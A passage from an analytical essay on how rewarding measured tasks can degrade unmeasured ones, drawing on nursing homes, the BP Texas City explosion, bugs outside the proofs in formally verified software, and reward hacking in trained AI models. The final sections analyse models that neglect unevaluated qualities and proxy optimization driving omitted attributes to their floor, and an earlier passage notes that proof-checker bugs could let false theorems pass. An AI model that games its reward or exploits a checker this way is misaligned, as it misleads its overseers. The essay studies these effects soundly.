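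About a fifth of the homes were nonprofits. Lu found no significant difference between how nonprofit and for-profit homes responded to the scores. This goes against one theory, that nonprofits have less reason to skimp on what customers can't see because they can't distribute the savings as profit. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported aspects, although only about half of the nonprofits had reported any figure for donations. Nonprofits received fewer citations overall, both before and after the scores were introduced.

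Residents were not necessarily worse off when unreported quality fell. Lu warned that nobody knew how much each aspect of quality was worth, and that the published scores might have covered the ones that matter most for old people's health. Moving an hour of a nurse's time from organizing activities to getting people out of bed could be worthwhile. Lu still supported publication in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), given to a U.S. Senate committee, describing the neglect of undisclosed quality as "teaching to the test" but arguing that disclosure had helped homes meet minimum standards. Lu also cited research finding that after the agency introduced a five-star rating in 2008, one-star homes lost customers and five-star homes gained them.

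### Staffing on inspection days

A principal who measures quality only on certain days leaves quality on the remaining days unmeasured. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records from nearly all American nursing homes to study staffing around annual inspections. They compared each day's staffing with staffing at the same home in the same month on the same day of the week, so that ordinary patterns such as lower weekend staffing wouldn't affect the results.

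At the peak of the response, nurses worked 10.2 more hours a day per home than usual and nursing assistants 6.6 more. These increases equal 26 and 38 percent of the normal difference between a weekday and a weekend. Daily admissions fell by as much as 9 percent. Temporary discharges rose by 4 percent, and nearly all of these patients later returned to the same home, mostly after a hospital stay. With fewer residents, each one got more staff time. Almost all of these changes ended as soon as the inspectors left, and staffing dipped slightly below its usual level the next day.

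The inspections are supposed to be a surprise, but Chen and Dillender cite suggestions that homes sometimes know when to expect them. Homes could also respond after the inspectors arrive, since a visit often lasts several days.

This kind of shift over time could easily happen at the shuttle company. If the regulator counts remote supervisors on one day a year, the company can add an extra supervisor for that day. The braking proof is less vulnerable because it still holds after the inspection, as long as the company keeps running the version of the controller that the proof covers.

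Despite the temporary staffing, the inspection ratings were still informative. Patients who live closer to a highly rated home are more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with how ill they are. Chen and Dillender used these differences in distance to estimate how the choice of home affected survival in 5.6 million cases. A stay in a home with an above-average inspection rating reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. The relationship was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. But ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in homes' effects on mortality.

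Chen and Dillender also studied how homes responded to 14 common kinds of citation with measurable outcomes. A citation can bring a fine, which gives the home a reason to fix the cited fault. Some kinds led to lasting improvements, while those with vaguer standards and smaller penalties had little effect. There was little evidence that citations affected other aspects of care for better or worse, which makes the study a counterexample to Lu's result. But correcting one fault may take little staff time, while raising several published scores at once takes many more hours.

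### BP's Texas City refinery

Experiments and staffing records provide little evidence about rare disasters, which are the main worry in safety certification. The best-documented case is the explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed. The tower overflowed into an old vent stack, liquid shot out of the top of the stack, and the vapor exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

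Refineries distinguish personal safety, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was very low. Safety counted for 10 percent of the site's bonus, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure in the formula was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 workers. In BP's version of that rate, a death counted the same as any other injury. The refinery tracked some process-safety work, such as equipment inspections and relief-valve tests, but left these measures out of the bonus.

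Meanwhile, process safety was getting worse. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only a third of the actions arising from its investigations of process-safety incidents. A behavioral program recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked that year, but these didn't usually cover the condition of the plant. In November 2004, managers showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work."

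The investigators found unusually direct evidence of how the rewards affected managers. Shortly before the explosion, consultants had surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The consultants reported that managers watched individual safety more closely because it counted for or against them while they were in the job. They also reported that saving money on upkeep was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, when someone else held the job.

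A made-up example shows why that is tempting. Suppose a well-kept refinery has a 1 in 30 chance of a disaster each year, and poor upkeep doubles it. A manager who neglects upkeep and leaves after three years still has an 81 percent chance of seeing no disaster, compared with 90 percent for a careful one, so the absence of a disaster is a very poor measure of a manager's work. Minor injuries are common enough to produce a useful figure every year, but that figure doesn't measure how well a manager prevents disasters.

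BP's executives also seem to have misread the figures. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. A BP vice president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the company's leaders had considered stepping in further at Texas City but hadn't because injury rates had improved. This problem differs from a badly designed bonus, because executives who received no bonus could have made the same mistake. The shuttle's staff might likewise take the braking proof as a sign that the sensors are safe.

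### What the refinery case can establish

The case shows that an organization can have good and improving figures for one kind of safety while another kind deteriorates, and that some people inside the organization saw the connection at the time. It is much less certain that the injury bonus caused the decline, because years of cost cutting by the refinery's owners are another strong explanation. Maintenance spending dropped by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. BP then set a target of cutting cash costs by a quarter and proposed another 25 percent budget cut for 2005.

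The two explanations overlap, since cost targets made up half of the bonus, compared with 10 percent for safety. If a reward drew money away from maintenance, it was more likely the reward for low costs than the reward for few injuries. This still fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with cost as the measured task and maintenance as the unmeasured one. But the lesson is different, because removing injuries from the formula would probably have done little for the distillation tower if managers had still earned bonuses for spending less on it.

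At least one cause was an old defect. The vent stack dated from the 1950s, and nobody had ever connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapor safely. Amoco replaced the equipment with a similar system in 1997, and in 2002 BP chose a cheaper option over a flare. The bonus did not cause the original fault, but it may have influenced the decision to leave it in place.

The Baker Panel's findings are better evidence of a pattern than of a cause. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found effective management of personal safety alongside serious weaknesses in process safety. Its instructions left the causes of the explosion to other investigators. It also said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. Because all five refineries belonged to BP, the panel had no comparison group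 that rewarded managers differently.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* that the industry had typically judged safety by personal injuries. Most refineries that did so never had an explosion on the scale of BP's, so relying on injury rates can't be enough to cause one. In 2010 the industry adopted a standard set of process-safety indicators. Researchers would learn more about incentives by comparing refineries that tied managers' bonuses to these indicators with refineries that only published them than by investigating another single accident.

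Rewards may also have distorted the regulator's work. The investigators concluded that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. A regulator that chooses which sites to inspect using the same partial measure as the firm is unlikely to notice the risks the firm neglects.

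### Why the results differ

| Setting | Did the rewarded or reported part improve? | Did the rest get worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian workers on a fixed wage | Yes, by 29 percent | Yes |
| Fujian workers on a piece rate | Slightly | Not detectably |
| Teachers in Kenya and India | Yes | Not on the outcomes measured |
| Medical care in California | No | No |
| Nursing homes that published scores | Partly | Yes, mainly outside medical and personal care |
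| Nursing homes that received citations | Partly | Little evidence either way |
| Texas City refinery | Yes | Yes, but perhaps because of budget cuts |

Differences in the size of the response explain some of the disagreement. A weak reward produces little extra work and so little neglect. The rewarded work barely changed in the studies of piece-rate workers and of medical care in California, so they provide little evidence about how strongly the tasks compete. A shuttle company that can't carry passengers without a certificate will certainly respond to it, so the studies with strong responses are more relevant. But the amount of neglect depends on how much extra work the certificate demands, as the arithmetic of the pass mark showed.

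How strongly measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort depends on the work. A factory worker who both packs and checks products can pack faster by checking less. A nurse getting a resident out of bed can also notice a rash, but can't organize the afternoon's music at the same time. No study here measured this competition beforehand and then used it to predict which tasks would suffer. For the shuttle, a researcher could measure it by checking time sheets before the certification project starts to see whether the engineers who will write the proof also test the sensors.

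Professional motive protects unmeasured quality less than one might hope. Nonprofit nursing homes provided better care on average than for-profit ones, yet they responded to the published scores in much the same way. The engineer's cost function from the 1991 model gives a similar result. When the tasks are substitutes, doubling the engineer's own motive to do both raises sensor care without a bonus from 0.67 to 1.33 units, but a bonus of 0.5 for the proof still reduces it by the same 0.33 units. The sensors end up in better condition because their care started from a higher level. Motive may matter more in other settings. For-profit homes added more staff than others for inspections, and Fryer and Holden's study of payments to students found harm to unrewarded work among low achievers but not among high achievers.

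A correlation between measured and unmeasured quality can also be misleading, because it can persist while unmeasured quality falls. Suppose a well-run nursing home scores 80 on both and a badly run one scores 60 on both. After the government publishes the measured scores, each home gains 4 points on measured quality and loses 2 on unmeasured quality. The first home now has 84 and 78, and the second has 64 and 58. Families who choose by the published score still pick the better home, and a researcher would still find that high scores go with good care, but the unmeasured part of care has become worse in both homes. A safety certificate could likewise remain a good guide to which shuttle company is better run, even if every company maintained its sensors slightly less well in order to get it.

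## Where defects are found in formally verified software

Formally verified software resembles the shuttle's braking controller more closely than factories or nursing homes do. Researchers can usually work out which parts of a program the proofs cover, then sort its faults by whether they lie inside or outside those parts. Most of the faults they have found lie outside. That could be a sign of neglect, but the same pattern would appear if the proofs worked and nobody had changed anything else.

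The pattern goes back at least to 2011, when Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs and compares how different compilers handle them. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but did find some in its unverified front end.

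*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs. The researchers read the code and specifications, fed the systems faulty network traffic and file operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

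| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proved program and the operating system | 11 | Verdi expected one network read to return a client's whole request, so a partial request crashed the server |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a duplicated request takes effect only once |
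| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is informative because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included them. Many of the known bugs they reviewed in mature, unverified distributed systems were in the protocols. In the verified systems, the parts with bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, while the whole systems had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines. But 16 bugs in three prototypes are too few to give a reliable rate for verified software in general.

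### Thirteen faults in libcrux and hpke-rs

The most detailed recent case concerns two libraries that Cryspen developed in the programming language Rust. Libcrux contains cryptographic routines, many of which have proofs, and hpke-rs implements a standard method of encrypting messages to a public key. The messaging service Signal uses code from both. Later versions of *Verification Theatre* call the developer CE Labs, which Cryspen spun off in June 2026.

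Kobeissi lists thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code.

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A substitute for a missing processor instruction passed on the wrong arguments | The same input gave different keys and signatures on different machines |
| Versions of the code for different processors ordered bytes differently | Some decryption failed in Signal |
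| Nobody had written a required check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker could make the encryption keys predictable |
| A message counter was too small | After about 4.3 billion messages, it reused numbers that must never repeat |
| The code accepted two equivalent forms of each signature | Anyone could turn a valid signature into another valid one |
| Key generation fixed certain bits too early | Keys lost 5 of their 256 bits of randomness |
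| A wrapper stopped the program when decryption failed | One malformed message could crash it |
| A signature check used roughly twice the correct limit | The check could never reject anything |
| Another signature check looked at the previous row's count | Some malformed signatures could pass |

The crash shows how a fault can arise just outside the code that a proof covers. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error, but the unverified code around it responded by stopping the program. The correct response was already written, but somebody had commented it out.

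The check with the wrong limit is equally simple. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), in one version of the signature scheme no number in a signature can exceed 131,072, and the verifier should reject any that reaches 130,994. The code set the limit at 262,066, so the check could never reject anything. The signing code in the same file had the right limit.

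The remaining four faults were in specifications and proofs. One was a rounding error in a specification. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then discard the remainder. The formula for compressing a number divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. The formula for decompressing divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664 in both formulas. With d = 1, it therefore decompressed 0 to 1,664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

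The program itself used the correct formula. As Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* points out, an attempt to complete the proof would either have shown that the program matched the wrong mathematics or, more likely, have failed and exposed the mistake. Nobody noticed the mistake because the build settings "admitted" the relevant module, meaning the proof checker accepted its claims without checking them.

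Another specification left out a step of the encryption. The third fault was a false lemma that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit, and the fourth was a definition of multiplication that squared the first number and ignored the second. All four were faults in the evidence for the program, and none made the running program give a wrong answer. A shuttle company could make the same kind of mistake by proving its braking rule against a wrong stopping-distance formula.

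Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) reported five more bugs in related projects, outside the thirteen.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied on the company's behalf on February 12, 2026, after the first findings but before those about specifications. Bhargavan acknowledged two of the faults in libcrux, including one of Bhargavan's own in code that the test machines never ran, but also said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software answered with the rounding mistake, the missing encryption step and the false lemma.

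Both sides have a point, depending on what "verified code" means. None of the thirteen faults contradicts Bhargavan's claim if the term covers only the parts of the program whose proofs a checker has accepted, but the false lemma does if it covers everything that Cryspen's documentation marked as verified. The project's status page listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified for correctness, while a comment in the file gave the module a weaker status and the default build accepted it without checking its proofs.

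The two accounts conflict more directly on whether the project regularly checked its proofs. Bhargavan wrote that every proposed change had to pass verification of all the code before the developers merged it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that used the setting that turns on the slower proofs, including the one with the false lemma.

Both sides also have a commercial interest. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits. In May 2026 it released a free competitor to hpke-rs, and Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) advised readers to avoid libcrux. Cryspen was founded to bring verification tools to commercial software, according to Cryspen's *About us*, so its business depends on customers valuing proofs.

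Kobeissi is not the only source for several of the faults. The developers fixed both signature checks in March 2026 and credited the discoverer. In August, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) recorded two of the others, the loss of randomness in key generation and the crash when decryption failed, in a public vulnerability database. The interpretation of the faults deserves more caution, especially the suggestion that verification had led the developers to neglect ordinary engineering.

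### The comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi also found the same types of gap in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The main difference was how the two organizations managed them. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of the library, checks them automatically after every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors.

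Amazon's proofs are also stronger for some parts of the code than for others. SoS-VO's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* describes proofs about hand-written assembly code and proofs that the C code uses memory and data types safely. A C program could use both safely and still compute the wrong result. The library as a whole has also had ordinary vulnerabilities. For example, AISLE found that a function for checking documents with several signers validated only the last signer's certificate chain.

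This comparison suggests that verification doesn't necessarily lead to careless work on the unverified parts, since Amazon also does a lot of verification. But Amazon is a far larger company with an older library, and either difference could explain its better management.

### A compression program built by AI agents

A post on kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

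The test used an AI agent, Claude, which received the code without its theorems or documentation so that it wouldn't give up on a program it knew to be proved. Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of lean-zip for about 19 hours. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. In 105.8 million runs, they found no memory faults in the proved code and two faults elsewhere.

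One defect was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved only about 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this.

The other defect was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. The code used the size given in the file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual size of the file.

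The theorems may not fully explain the absence of memory faults in lean-zip, because Lean prevents many such faults in any program written in it, with or without proofs. Comparing lean-zip with an unverified compression program written in Lean would be a fairer test of the theorems.

Effort shifting could explain only one of the two faults. The runtime fault is a leftover defect, because it affected every version of Lean 4 and would have existed even if nobody had written lean-zip. The archive reader's fault is a missing check that its author could have added, so effort shifting could explain it. But deciding whether the proofs drew attention away from the archive reader would require knowing how the same ten agents would have written it with no theorems to prove.

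### Faults in the proof checker

Every Lean proof also relies on the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof because it exploited a kernel bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and the developers published a fix an hour after the report.

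The bug was serious because anything follows from a contradiction, so a malicious program could use it to make Lean accept any theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug also defeated Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

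Other faults appeared around the same time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a different kernel bug. Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Comparator could catch it. Later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited a mismatch between the definition of a text operation and its compiled version. This was not a kernel bug, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof also relied on compiled code.

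An honest engineer is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident while proving a braking rule, but a dishonest company could exploit one deliberately. A regulator who reran the same version of the checker would then get the same wrong answer. The kernel bug isn't evidence that Lean's users shifted their effort, because they didn't write the kernel and it would have had the same fault however they divided their time.

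### Why the counts don't show that effort moved

Besides counting faults, Symbolic Software wrote that the bugs in Cryspen's libraries suggest a process that "prioritized the verifiable core" over the engineering around it. Its only evidence for this claim about effort is the bugs themselves.

The share of faults that lie outside the proofs doesn't show whether developers neglected the unproved code. Suppose a program has 20 faults in its 10,000-line core and 8 in its 2,000 lines of interface code, so the interface has 29 percent of the faults. If the developers prove the core correct, removing all 20 faults there, and leave the interface unchanged, the interface then has 100 percent of the faults, but still only 8 of them, or 4 per thousand lines. If they also neglect the interface and its faults rise to 12, its share is still 100 percent.

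Defect density, the number of faults per thousand lines, is more useful, but reviewers find only some of the faults that exist. Kobeissi's audit method begins by mapping which code the proofs leave out, and reviewers who look hardest there will tend to find more faults there. Suppose reviewers find 9 faults in 3,000 unproved lines of a verified project and 6 in 3,000 similar lines of an ordinary project, so the verified project has the higher measured density. If the same reviewers had caught 90 percent of faults planted in the verified project as a test but only 50 percent of those planted in the ordinary one, the best estimates of the total faults would be 10 and 12, and the ordinary project would have the higher estimated density.

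The nearest thing to such a comparison for hpke-rs is rust-hpke, an older library that does the same job. Symbolic Software has reported no audit findings against rust-hpke, but it hasn't said whether it searched both libraries equally hard. Ordinary libraries aren't always written carefully either. Symbolic Software's own implementation of an encryption method once had a timing weakness that also affected the method's reference code.

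### What would show a shift

The most direct evidence would be time records showing that a team spent fewer hours testing its interface code after starting a proof project, while a similar team without a proof project did not reduce its testing.

For open-source software, the version history is a rougher substitute. A researcher could count the tests that developers added to unproved modules each month, before and after they began verifying the rest, and do the same for similar projects without proofs. The history also shows when each fault was introduced. The wrong limit in libcrux's signature check dates from January 2025, months after Cryspen had begun writing the specification for its encryption code. Effort shifting would produce this order of events, but a young library gains new code and new faults whether or not anyone is verifying it.

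Continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever someone changes the code, would provide another measure of whether proof work drew effort away from testing. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux's tests ran on only a few mainstream kinds of processor, and that users of HACL*, an earlier verified library, often found bugs on machines that its automatic tests didn't cover. Gaps like these explain how faults escaped, but they would indicate a shift in effort only if coverage had shrunk, or grown more slowly than in similar projects, after the proof work began.

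The history of libcrux contains one sign that verification work affected unproved code. In November 2025 a developer rewrote the loop that checks part of a signature because the original triggered a bug in Eurydice, a tool that translates Rust into C. Symbolic Software thinks the rewrite made a missing check harder to spot, although the earlier version may have lacked it too. A proof project's tools can therefore make other work harder even when the team has plenty of time.

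### Projects that replaced tests with proofs

Aviation is a promising place to look for a shift, because developers have openly replaced some tests with proofs. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for airborne software, allows formal analysis to replace some testing. Airbus has used "unit proof" for some A380 software, in which engineers prove, rather than test, that a small piece of code meets its specification.

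Replacing a unit test with a proof substitutes one check of a piece of code for another, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the checking of anything else. But a test also runs the compiled program, so it may reveal a fault in the compiler or the processor, which a proof about the source code can't do. Replacing tests can therefore leave the parts the proof doesn't cover with less checking, even if nobody spends fewer hours on them. DO-333 limits this danger by still requiring tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft. To learn whether effort shifted, researchers would need to know how Airbus's engineers used the time they had previously spent on unit tests.

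Pfleeger and Hatton's 1997 study of CDIS, a British air-traffic information system, came closer to the right comparison, because some of the system's modules had a formal design and others an informal one. They found no compelling evidence that formal design alone produced better code, although formal design combined with thorough testing produced very reliable software. But the developers had kept their tests, so CDIS doesn't show what happens when proofs replace them. The study also lacked a matching project without formal methods, which would be needed to tell whether the informal modules had received less care than usual.

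Broader surveys weren't designed to answer this question. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 30 systems, including the software of an airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris. Its main table lists the verification effort as 19 person-years for the naval system SHOLIS, 31.2 for seL4 and over 50 for iFACTS, which British air-traffic controllers use. The table has no column for the hours each team spent on testing before or after verification.

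Some organizations add proofs without giving up their other checks. Apple says it combined formal verification of its new cryptographic code with extensive conventional testing, simulation and independent review. This suggests that proofs need not displace tests, although a company with Apple's budget can afford both more easily than a small shuttle maker.

AI may soon make a cleaner experiment possible. In slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan estimated that verifying one component takes many PhD-student years. By August 2026, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) had reported a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $467. People still had to supply the top-level requirements and a library of trusted facts. The system didn't change the program, and its proofs covered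 the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors.

If developers neglected those faster versions after receiving such a proof, misplaced confidence or weaker demands from customers would be a more likely explanation than lack of time, because the proof had taken the developers almost no time. If the neglect appeared only in projects whose own engineers had spent years on the proofs, competition for their time would be the better explanation.

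### Whether proofs help reviewers concentrate on the gaps

Bhargavan's main argument is that proofs remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. HACL*, for example, has 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 675 hours to read the generated code and nine to read the supporting code. Bhargavan also reports that over nine years the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the supporting code. The supporting code is therefore a sensible place to start a review.

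Fonseca and colleagues applied the same idea in a testing toolkit that skips the proved components and focuses on where they meet other code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share in a new system. Verification work has also directly improved unproved code. Cryspen used formal specifications to find and fix bugs in Rust's own libraries for fast processor instructions, on which libcrux relies.

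But the libcrux faults show that developers don't always use the opportunity. A published standard explicitly required the missing zero check, and a reviewer with that standard at hand could have found the omission without any knowledge of proofs. Instead, an outsider reported it. This is consistent with Bhargavan's view, which was only that proofs allow reviewers to concentrate on the gaps, and that manual review and testing remain essential. However, a regulator can't assume that reviewers will concentrate on the gaps.

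The argument also depends on reviewers knowing where the gaps are. The library's own description, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), lists serialization (converting numbers to and from bytes) among the verified parts. But the false lemma was in a serialization module whose proofs the default build didn't check. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly on Kobeissi's side, only 58.4 percent of the library's deployed encryption code has checked proofs. If that is right, more than two-fifths of that code needed reading, and a reviewer who believed the proofs covered everything would have skipped it.

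## A trained AI model as the agent

The shuttle's engineers respond to rewards when they choose how to spend their time. The AI model that recognizes pedestrians in the camera's images also responds to rewards, because training makes its high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the score depends on how many pedestrians the model detects but not on how accurately it estimates their distance. The braking proof relies on those distance estimates, so it matters whether training for detection makes them worse.

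Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's work to AI rewards in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They argued that designers often treat several tasks as one. For example, "get coffee" means getting coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for making a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but can hardly measure how well it makes room for other drivers. They concluded that the designer may need to weaken the reward for a fast trip so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving has some effect.

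They also pointed out that a worker paid for each box moved across a room will still walk around a vase, because breaking it could bring a bill, a reprimand or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons. In the 1991 model, the engineer took some care over the sensors out of personal motivation. A trained model has a similar motive only if its training or instructions supplied one.

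### When a reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied an AI system whose objective, called a proxy, includes only J of the L attributes of the world that people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

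By Theorem 1, if this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This may be harmless if the floor is tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for serious harm. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually lowers utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

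A small example shows why the floor matters. Let d be detection and a the accuracy of distance estimates, with d + a at most 0 and utility equal to −e⁻ᵈ − e⁻ᵃ. When both are 0, utility is −2. A system rewarded only for detection lowers a to its floor and raises d by the same amount. Utility then drops to −3.1 if the floor is −1 and to −20.1 if it is −3, because each further gain in detection adds less utility while each further loss of accuracy removes more.

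The same system can do some good first. If it starts with d = −1 and a = 1, utility rises from −3.1 to −2 before it falls again, so a system too weak to push d past 0 would only raise utility. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved more generally that, under their conditions, nearly any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, while limiting its capability to the right degree produces valuable results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed holding the omitted attributes constant or continuing to revise the proxy as the world changes.

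### A fixed budget of effort

Most trained models still respond to some of what their reward omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for this by giving the model a mixture of aims. Its setup has five parts.

- **Quality.** The output has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K smaller than N.
- **Effort.** The model divides a fixed budget among the dimensions. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns.
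- **True value, wᵢ.** This is how much the designer values each unit of quality in dimension i. The total value is the sum of all the wᵢgᵢ(eᵢ).
- **Reward weight, rᵢ.** This is how much the evaluation rewards each unit of quality in a dimension it covers.
- **Alignment gap, λ.** This number between 0 and 1 measures how far the reward drives the model's behavior, as opposed to the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing the model's behavior with and without evaluation.

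The model acts as if it weighted each evaluated dimension by λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and every other dimension by (1 − λ)wᵢ.

By Proposition 1, unevaluated dimensions get less effort than the designer would want, and total value is lower than it could be. The proof uses the ratio ρᵢ of the model's weight on dimension i to that dimension's true value wᵢ. This ratio is 1 − λ for an unevaluated dimension and larger for an evaluated one, because rᵢ is positive.

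1. In the ideal division, another unit of effort is worth the same amount, m, in every dimension, so wᵢgᵢ′ = m. In the model's division, ρᵢwᵢgᵢ′ = m* in every dimension.
2. Suppose that the model gave some unevaluated dimension at least its ideal effort. Because returns diminish, gᵢ′ would be no higher there than in the ideal division, so m* would be at most (1 − λ)m.
3. In any dimension, gᵢ′ in the model's division is m*/(ρᵢm) times its ideal value. This would be at most 1 for the unevaluated dimensions and less than 1 for the evaluated ones. A lower gᵢ′ means more effort.
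4. Every dimension would then get at least its ideal effort, and the evaluated ones would get more. That exceeds the budget, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Diminishing returns also make the ideal division unique, so any other division produces less value.

Suppose the pedestrian model is evaluated on detection but not on distance accuracy. Both have a true value of 1, r is 1 and g(e) = √e. The model's effort on each task is then proportional to the square of that task's weight. At λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for detection and 0.5 for distance accuracy, so the model puts four times as much effort into detection.

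| λ | Effort on detection | Effort on distance | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

The proof needs two conditions that the paper's statement leaves out. At least one dimension must be evaluated, since otherwise all the weights shrink by the same factor and the model divides its effort ideally whatever λ is. Every dimension must also get some effort in both the ideal division and the model's. For example, if g(e) = ln(1 + e), the budget is 1, and the true values are 10 for detection and 1 for distance, the ideal is to spend the whole budget on detection. The model does the same, so nothing is lost.

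### Errors in the distortion index

Wang and Huang's main practical proposal is a "distortion index", the ratio ρᵢ. They suggest computing it before a developer releases a model, to predict which qualities the model will overdo or neglect. According to their Corollary 1, if all dimensions have the same production function, a dimension with a higher index gets more effort.

This is wrong when the true values differ. Suppose detection is worth 1 and distance accuracy is worth 4, with r = 2 for detection and λ = 0.5. The model's weights are then 1.5 and 2, so the indices are 1.5 for detection and 0.5 for distance. But with g(e) = √e, detection gets 36 percent of the effort and distance gets 64 percent. The proof mistakenly treats wᵢ as the same for every dimension.

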